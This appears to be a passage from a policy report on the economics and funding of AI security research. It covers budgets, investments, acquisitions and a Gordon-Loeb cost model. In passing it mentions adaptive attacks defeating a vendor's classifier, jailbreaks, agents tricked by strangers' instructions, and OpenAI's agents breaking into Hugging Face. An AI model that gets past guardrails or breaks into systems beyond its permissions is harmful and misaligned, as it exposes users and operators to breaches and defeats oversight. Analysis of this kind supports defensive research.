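Developers also give computing instead of cash. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are for detecting biological threats, so they don't count as security research, but they illustrate how the stated value of an in-kind gift can exceed its cost to the giver. This happens when a company values credits at the price a customer would pay.

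Better disclosure would require companies to decide how to classify work that has more than one purpose. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks both to measure its models' security and as training data to improve the product. If one company counted the whole cost of such work as security research and another counted it as product development, their published totals for security research would differ even if they did the same work.

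### Investors and company purchases

On 3 September 2026, HiddenLayer, a security company in Austin, Texas, announced that it had raised $100 million from private investors, about nine times the 2026 budget of the US government's CAISI. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reports that the company will expand the part of its product that protects AI systems while they run, especially coding agents.

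Larger companies have also been buying firms that test or protect AI. In 2026 OpenAI bought Promptfoo, the company behind the open-source testing tool, so a tool that customers use to compare models from rival developers now belongs to one of those developers. In 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and F5, which sells networking equipment and software, agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI.

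The price of an acquisition is a poor measure of research spending. F5 paid $180 million to CalypsoAI's owners, so the firm itself had more money for experiments only if F5 chose to provide it. Adding acquisition prices to earlier investments would also count some value twice, because investors fund start-ups partly in the hope that somebody will buy them.

Most of the money that does reach the engineers goes into products, because the company earns it back by selling them. A bank that buys a filter for its chatbot has little reason to pay for a general study of when such filters fail, since its competitors could read the results for free. The vendor has even less reason to publish a study showing that its own filter fails.

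Later in the year that Palo Alto bought Protect AI, for example, Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks usually got past the company's classifier. Customers needed to know this, but it took researchers from outside the company to publish it.

Security companies publish some research, especially when they find flaws in other companies' products. Aim Security's report on Microsoft's Copilot and Radware's on ChatGPT were useful to the public and also good advertising. A company gets much less attention for showing that a testing method is unreliable or for repeating somebody else's experiment, so that work depends more on public and charitable money.

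Universities also need computing power for this work. In June, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers and students, began as a pilot in 2024. Obernolte, who sponsored this bill too, worries that advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call.

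The table lists the main figures. Several cover more than security, and figures for different periods need adjustment before they are added together.

| Kind | Recipient or programme | Amount | Date and period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | UK AI Security Institute | £240m | June 2025, for 2026-27 to 2029-30 | Committed |
| Public | UK AI Security Institute, increase | £120m | October 2026 | Announced |
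| Public | UK Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.2m | November 2024, first round | Announced |
| Public | CAISI | $11m | US fiscal year 2026 | Committed |
| Public | CAISI, proposed total | $27m–$28m | US fiscal year 2027 | Requested |
| Public | NSF, all computer security | $60m | Round closing January 2027 | Announced |
| Public | DARPA's SABER, one contract | $3.9m | Reported February 2026 | Committed |
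| Public | EU's ELSA network | About €7.5m | Three years from September 2022 | Committed |
| Philanthropic | Open Philanthropy, 21 safety topics | About $40m | Call of February 2025 | Announced |
| Philanthropic and developers | AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | October 2023 | Announced |
| Developers | Google, rewards for AI flaws | Over $430,000 | Up to October 2025 | Spent |
| Developers | Anthropic, jailbreak prizes | $55,000 | February 2025 | Spent |
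| Commercial | HiddenLayer, investment | $100m | September 2026 | Raised |
| Commercial | CalypsoAI, bought by F5 | $180m | September 2025 | Purchase price |

### The comparison with capital spending

All these sums are small compared with what the largest technology companies are spending on data centres and equipment. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, or roughly $84 million an hour, which is slightly more than AISI's £60 million (about $80 million) a year.

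Public funding is small even on a deliberately generous count. If AISI spent its entire £360 million in a single year, Congress gave CAISI the full $28 million, and every other public sum in the table also went to AI security that year, the total would be about $600 million, or 0.08% of the four companies' capital spending.

Security research may be badly underfunded, but the ratio can't show this because the cost of research doesn't rise in step with the number of data centres. If a team spends $2 million developing a better way to test email agents, the method costs the same to develop whether a thousand companies use such agents or a million. The harm from a missed flaw does grow with the number of users, which is a good argument for spending more as AI spreads, but that argument depends on how much harm research could prevent, not on what data centres cost.

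The two figures in the ratio also aren't directly comparable. Capital spending includes land, power equipment and computers for ordinary cloud services, and some of Amazon's pays for warehouses. The research figure leaves out nearly everything that developers spend on their own security. Some of that security spending may instead be counted as capital spending, which includes the company-owned computers that run automated attackers.

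The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to security. If the four companies halved their capital spending next year, public security research would double as a share of that spending, even if no one ran any additional tests.

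## How much research is needed, and on what?

There is no accepted figure for how much research AI security needs. A funder could base an estimate on what attackers can afford, what attacks cost their victims, or a share of what companies spend on AI, but each approach needs at least one number that nobody has measured.

### What attackers can spend

In NIST's announcement of his proof, Vassilev describes the economic goal of reaching a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He accepts that maintaining that state may be expensive.

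To turn this goal into a research budget, a funder would need to know how much attackers can spend, how much a new exploit costs them now, and how much each extra pound of research raises that cost. AISI's timed jailbreaks give a rough idea of the current cost for a few chatbots. Nobody seems to have measured how much research raises it, and Vassilev gives no figures for any of the three.

The goal must also account for attackers reusing a discovery. Vassilev points out that once hackers find a flaw in one company's system, they usually soon exploit it in others that share the weakness. Suppose a gang needs £20,000 to find a way to trick a certain kind of email agent, and each victim brings in £500. The gang profits only if it reaches more than 40 victims. Researchers could make the attack unprofitable by doubling the cost of discovery or, just as effectively, by halving the number of victims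 the gang reaches before the flaw is fixed.

Some attackers don't need to make a profit. According to Vassilev, exploits for conventional software have often required the resources of a state, and a state may spend far more on an attack than it could steal. Better guardrails alone may never make attacks expensive enough to deter such an adversary, which is a reason to spend part of the research funding on limiting damage.

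### What attacks cost their victims

Economists usually start from the victim's losses. The best-known model comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company chooses how much to spend on security, z, to make this as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and S(z, v) is the chance that remains after it spends z. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack, so the expected loss without extra spending is vL. Each extra pound reduces the expected loss by less than the one before, so the company should stop when the next pound would reduce it by only a pound.

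Gordon and Loeb worked out the best z for two families of S:

S = v/(az + 1)ᵇ, with b at least 1

S = v^(az + 1)

In both families, *a* measures how much protection each pound buys. The best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

Take the simplest case, S = v/(az + 1), for a company with an expected loss of £5 million. The best spending is then

z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

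Suppose a is 1 when z is in millions of pounds, and then attackers improve so much that a falls by half.

| | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best spending | £1.24m | £1.16m |
| Expected loss that remains | £2.24m | £3.16m |
| Total cost | £3.47m | £4.32m |

The company is worse off by £0.85 million, yet it should spend slightly less on security because each pound now buys less protection. A company with twice as much at stake should raise its spending from £2.16 million to £2.47 million, while one with an expected loss of £1.5 million should stop buying extra protection. Changes in security budgets therefore do not reliably show whether the threat has grown.

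Research that restored a to 1 would save the first company £0.85 million. If 1,000 companies were in the same position, it would save them about £850 million.

That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If each company's expected loss were £2.5 million instead of £5 million, the saving would fall by almost two thirds, to £0.31 million. If the research raised *a* only from 0.5 to 0.6, the saving would be £0.22 million. The research might also fail. A £50 million programme with a one in ten chance of restoring *a* completely would have an expected benefit of £85 million, so it would be worth funding. If the chance were one in twenty, the expected benefit would be about £43 million, which is less than the programme would cost.

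Gordon and Loeb list several limits of their model. There is no simple way to estimate the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds or the loss that would follow. The model covers a single period and a single threat, and they didn't intend it for national assets or catastrophic losses. It also treats the likelihood of attack as fixed, whereas real attackers study defences and adapt. For an AI product, the value of a could fall again within months of the research that restored it, and the £850 million would then be the value of an improvement that lasted only a few months.

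The 37% ceiling isn't universal either. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later explanation of the model, reports that mathematicians have extended the ceiling to many other forms of S, but it can fail when their assumptions don't hold. One of the original assumptions is that extra security has no fixed costs, but research is nearly all fixed cost. The model can therefore help value a research result, but 37% is not a guide to the share of national losses that a government should spend on research.

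### Why companies leave research to others

Suppose the research to restore a costs £50 million. It would save each of the 1,000 companies £0.85 million, or £850 million in total, which is 17 times the cost. No single company would pay £50 million to save £0.85 million. They could split the cost at £50,000 each, but if the results are public, each company does better by letting the others pay.

Economists call this kind of knowledge a public good because one company's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and it's hard to stop anyone from using it without paying. A security vendor can recover some of the cost by keeping the method secret and selling a product based on it, but then outsiders can't easily check whether the product works.

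Companies also underinvest when other people bear part of the loss. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily spend $100 to protect their own machines but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those machines being used to attack Amazon. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that such spillovers can make it rational for each firm to underinvest.

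According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon and others later extended the model to count outsiders' losses as well as the company's. If a breach at the company in the example also cost its customers an expected £5 million, the best level of spending for the company and its customers combined would be £2.16 million. The company would still spend £1.24 million if it counted only its own loss.

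Liability rules, as well as more funding, could help close that gap. Anderson compares banks in countries with different rules on disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. That was almost impossible, and the banks in those countries grew careless. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Making AI companies pay for the leaks their agents cause might therefore improve security without any new research programme, though it wouldn't give them a reason to share what they learn.

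Buyers also struggle to tell good security from bad. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. A used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so at first they offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and soon only bad cars are for sale, at $1,000. A company choosing a filter for its chatbot is in a similar position when every vendor can show a near-perfect score on a fixed list of attacks. Independent evaluation could help, but Anderson found that when vendors pay for the evaluation, they look for the most lenient evaluator.

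Two American proposals apply the public-good argument to AI. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) expects companies to fix failures that customers notice, such as bad service from a chatbot. He thinks they will spend too little on basic research into how models behave, on protection against attacks by states, and on failures that arise when many agents interact, where it's unclear who would be liable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, a policy article written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, adds that competition pushes developers to invest in more capable models.

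The case for public funding is weaker for some research than these proposals suggest. A few developers supply the models that most products use, so each gains a lot from making its own model harder to attack. OpenAI didn't need a subsidy to train GPT-Red. The case is much stronger for work that helps everyone but gives no company an advantage, such as comparing rival vendors' products or finding out which test results predict real attacks.

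### What people have asked for

The largest published funding demand comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (published in *Science* in May 2024). They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The research problems they list include robustness and better evaluations, but also bias and the inner workings of models, so security would get only part of the money. They compare the effort with spending on more capable AI, and cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. The estimate supports the claim that safety gets little attention, but they don't show why the share should be a third rather than a tenth or a half.

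Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a related choice in more detail. In the paper's reference case, a developer gives 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Moving some of the customers' share to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of a catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. The catastrophe is a loss of human control over AI, not an attack by outsiders.

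Gan's conclusion that safety research helps most when it is done early does bear on security, though. The reasoning is that whatever researchers learn lowers every later risk, which holds for security only if the knowledge stays useful. For example, a list of this month's jailbreaks may be useless in a year, but a way to keep an agent from acting on a stranger's instructions could protect many later products.

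Proposals specifically for AI security involve far less money. Kraprayoon recommends spending about $40 million a year on a fellowship for early-career researchers, combined with fast grants. That would support about 130 projects at once at $300,000 a year each, the highest rate in the NSF's main security programme. He also proposes a research consortium led by DARPA and the NSF, in which companies would provide access to models and computing. If Congress gave no new money, agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to this work and start the fellowship as a $5–10 million pilot.

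A Senate bill would have the Department of Homeland Security run two prize competitions. Congress.wiki's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025) lists $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, an average of $2 million a year. One competition would reward ways to understand how AI systems reach decisions. According to BillTrack50, the other would reward systems that resist malicious manipulation, and the department would then report to Congress on the remaining research gaps. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the bill a first step. In *Policy Recommendations*, the group had earlier asked Congress to give NIST the full $47.7 million the agency requested for AI research, standards and testing in fiscal 2025.

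Other groups ask for commitment more than for a particular sum. Beard (2025) reports in *National security think tank advocates for legislation to support research* that the think tank CNAS wants Congress to give CAISI "stable, long-term funding". The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI and giving it advanced platforms for testing models. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) argues for government investment on the grounds that legitimate worries about security are delaying the use of agents, especially in government, and that better security would speed up adoption. Support for more research therefore comes from people who disagree about much else in AI policy.

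These sums probably reflect what their supporters think Congress might approve. Kraprayoon, for example, doesn't estimate how many attacks $40 million a year would prevent. Funding labels can also be misleading. In October 2026, Britain announced about £600 million, which Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes as AI security funding, but the biggest part was for biosecurity.

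### What the money could buy

A funder can choose between projects without knowing the right total amount of funding. The main options are cheaper ways to find weaknesses, fixes that stop whole types of attack, designs that limit what an attack can do, better measurement, and shared reporting.

Public money probably adds least when it is spent on making weaknesses cheaper to find. The large developers already automate this search and have good reasons to continue. Free tools would help smaller companies, and public researchers can examine products whose makers don't want them examined. But attackers can also use published tools, and finding a weakness helps only once someone repairs it.

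Repairs that also stop variants of an attack would raise *a* in the Gordon-Loeb model. Researchers have shown that a few examples of a jailbreak can protect against many of its variants, but they have not shown that the protection lasts once attackers respond. A useful experiment would give new attackers the same budget before and after a repair and compare what a successful attack costs them. It should also count the legitimate requests that the repaired system refuses. If many groups ran this experiment in the same way, funders would begin to learn how much research raises attackers' costs, the number missing from Vassilev's goal.

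Secure design can reduce the damage from a successful attack as well as its likelihood. In the example, after attackers have improved, a design that halved L would lower the company's total cost from £4.32 million to £2.47 million. This saving of £1.85 million is more than twice that from restoring a. But if the design limits the agent's permissions so that it does £2 million less useful work, the company is better off without the design. Research that makes designs like CaMeL less restrictive could therefore be very valuable even if it added nothing to their security.

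The second family of S gives another reason to change the design. When almost every attack succeeds, a little extra filtering hardly helps, so the best amount to spend can be zero. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a company with $400,000 at stake should spend nothing extra if attacks succeed less than about 10% of the time or more than about 70%. If strangers can nearly always trick an agent, it may be better to remove its access to anything valuable.

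Better measurement makes all the other choices easier. In a survey of the economics of security, Anderson and Moore write that people can't manage risks better until they can measure them better, and that developers get no reward for stronger code when most users can't recognise it. Bengio and colleagues argue that developers should leave a wide safety margin because tests can miss dangerous abilities, and that better tests would allow a narrower one. A company might then remove restrictions it imposed only because it didn't know how secure its product was.

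Shared reporting mainly needs staff, rules and secure computers, but researchers still have to work out how to tell which other models a jailbreak affects. In the example of the gang, if a report reaches every affected company before the gang finds its 40th victim, the attack loses money even though the jailbreak was no more expensive to find.

Of these, measurement seems to deserve public funding most, because vendors have the least reason to pay for it or publish it, and without it a funder can't tell whether the other research is working. Secure design comes next, because a good design can protect many products for years. This ranking would change if experiments showed that repairs keep working against new attackers.

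The form of the funding matters too, because nobody knows in advance what a solution will cost. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that meets a stated standard. With either, the government pays only for success, but someone has to define success for AI security. A prize for passing a fixed list of attacks would reward the wrong thing, so the organisers would also have to pay skilled people to attack the entries for months. Kraprayoon would keep advance market commitments for goals with clear milestones and use fast grants for more exploratory work. He cites an earlier NSF scheme of small, quick grants in which more than 10% of projects led to transformative results. That rate may not carry over to security, but the scheme shows that a programme can be worthwhile even if most of its projects fail.

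### More testing, or designs that need less of it?

Vassilev wants organisations to commit to a constant search for weaknesses. Others would spend more on designs that leave less to search for, because testing seems to favour the attacker. Anderson makes this case with a simple calculation. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to come across any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender with ten million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of them, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug. (The paper has 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from its own assumptions, but the corrected numbers make the argument stronger.)

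AI could make security testing cheap. An AI agent can already run thousands of attacks in a few hours, and if the price keeps falling, a defender might be able to afford to search almost everywhere for weaknesses, continuously. Designs that sacrifice useful work for security would then be harder to justify.

Attackers get cheaper testing too, however. The table extends Anderson's calculation to the case where AI multiplies both sides' hours by the same amount.

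| Hours on both sides | Bugs the attacker finds in a year | Of these, bugs the defender has missed |
|---|---|---|
| As in Anderson's example | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as many | 10 | 9 |
| 100 times as many | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times as many | 1,000 | Fewer than 0.1 |

Cheaper testing for both sides at first helps the attacker, whose usable bugs rise from one to 37. It helps the defender only after the defender has found nearly all the bugs. If only the defender had 100 times as many hours, the attacker would still find one bug, but there would be only a 37% chance that the defender had missed it. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access to models that are good at finding flaws.

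The calculation assumes that the program has a limited number of bugs and that each one the defender finds gets fixed and stays fixed. Those assumptions are reasonable for the ordinary code in a sandbox or a link filter, but doubtful for a language model, because an attack has endless variants and a fix may not stop them. A defender might then stay in the upper rows of the table however cheap testing becomes. AI may therefore make testing good enough for the software around a model long before it does so for the model itself.

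Anderson describes two design changes that could solve the defender's problem. A single change can sometimes remove a whole class of bugs, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) prevents a common memory error. Engineers can also keep the security-critical part of a system small enough that they can find all its bugs. Suppose they shrink that part to a thousandth of its size, leaving 1,000 bugs, and each bug becomes a thousand times quicker to find because testers have less code to search. The defender's original ten million hours would then be enough to find nearly all of them without help from AI.

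Much of the dispute disappears when a system's design makes testing manageable. CaMeL's interpreter has far fewer possible behaviours to test than a language model, so the same money tests it more thoroughly. But CaMeL doesn't stop jailbreaks, and nobody has a comparable design for a general chatbot, so chatbot developers still depend on repeated testing and fast repair. Research on design looks like the better investment for agents that read strangers' text.

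Vendors may not adopt a safer design even when researchers provide one. Anderson explains that software companies often gain more from reaching the market first and making their products easy for developers to build on than from keeping the security-critical part small. Companies that sell AI agents face a similar temptation, since customers notice an unfinished task sooner than a risk that hasn't yet caused a loss.

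Testing is also limited by how many bug reports people can handle. Anderson jokes that his defender would send Microsoft so many that the company would start to ignore them. When attackers and defenders both use AI, there may be too few people to confirm reports and check repairs, so research that automates those steps could be more valuable than another way to find bugs.
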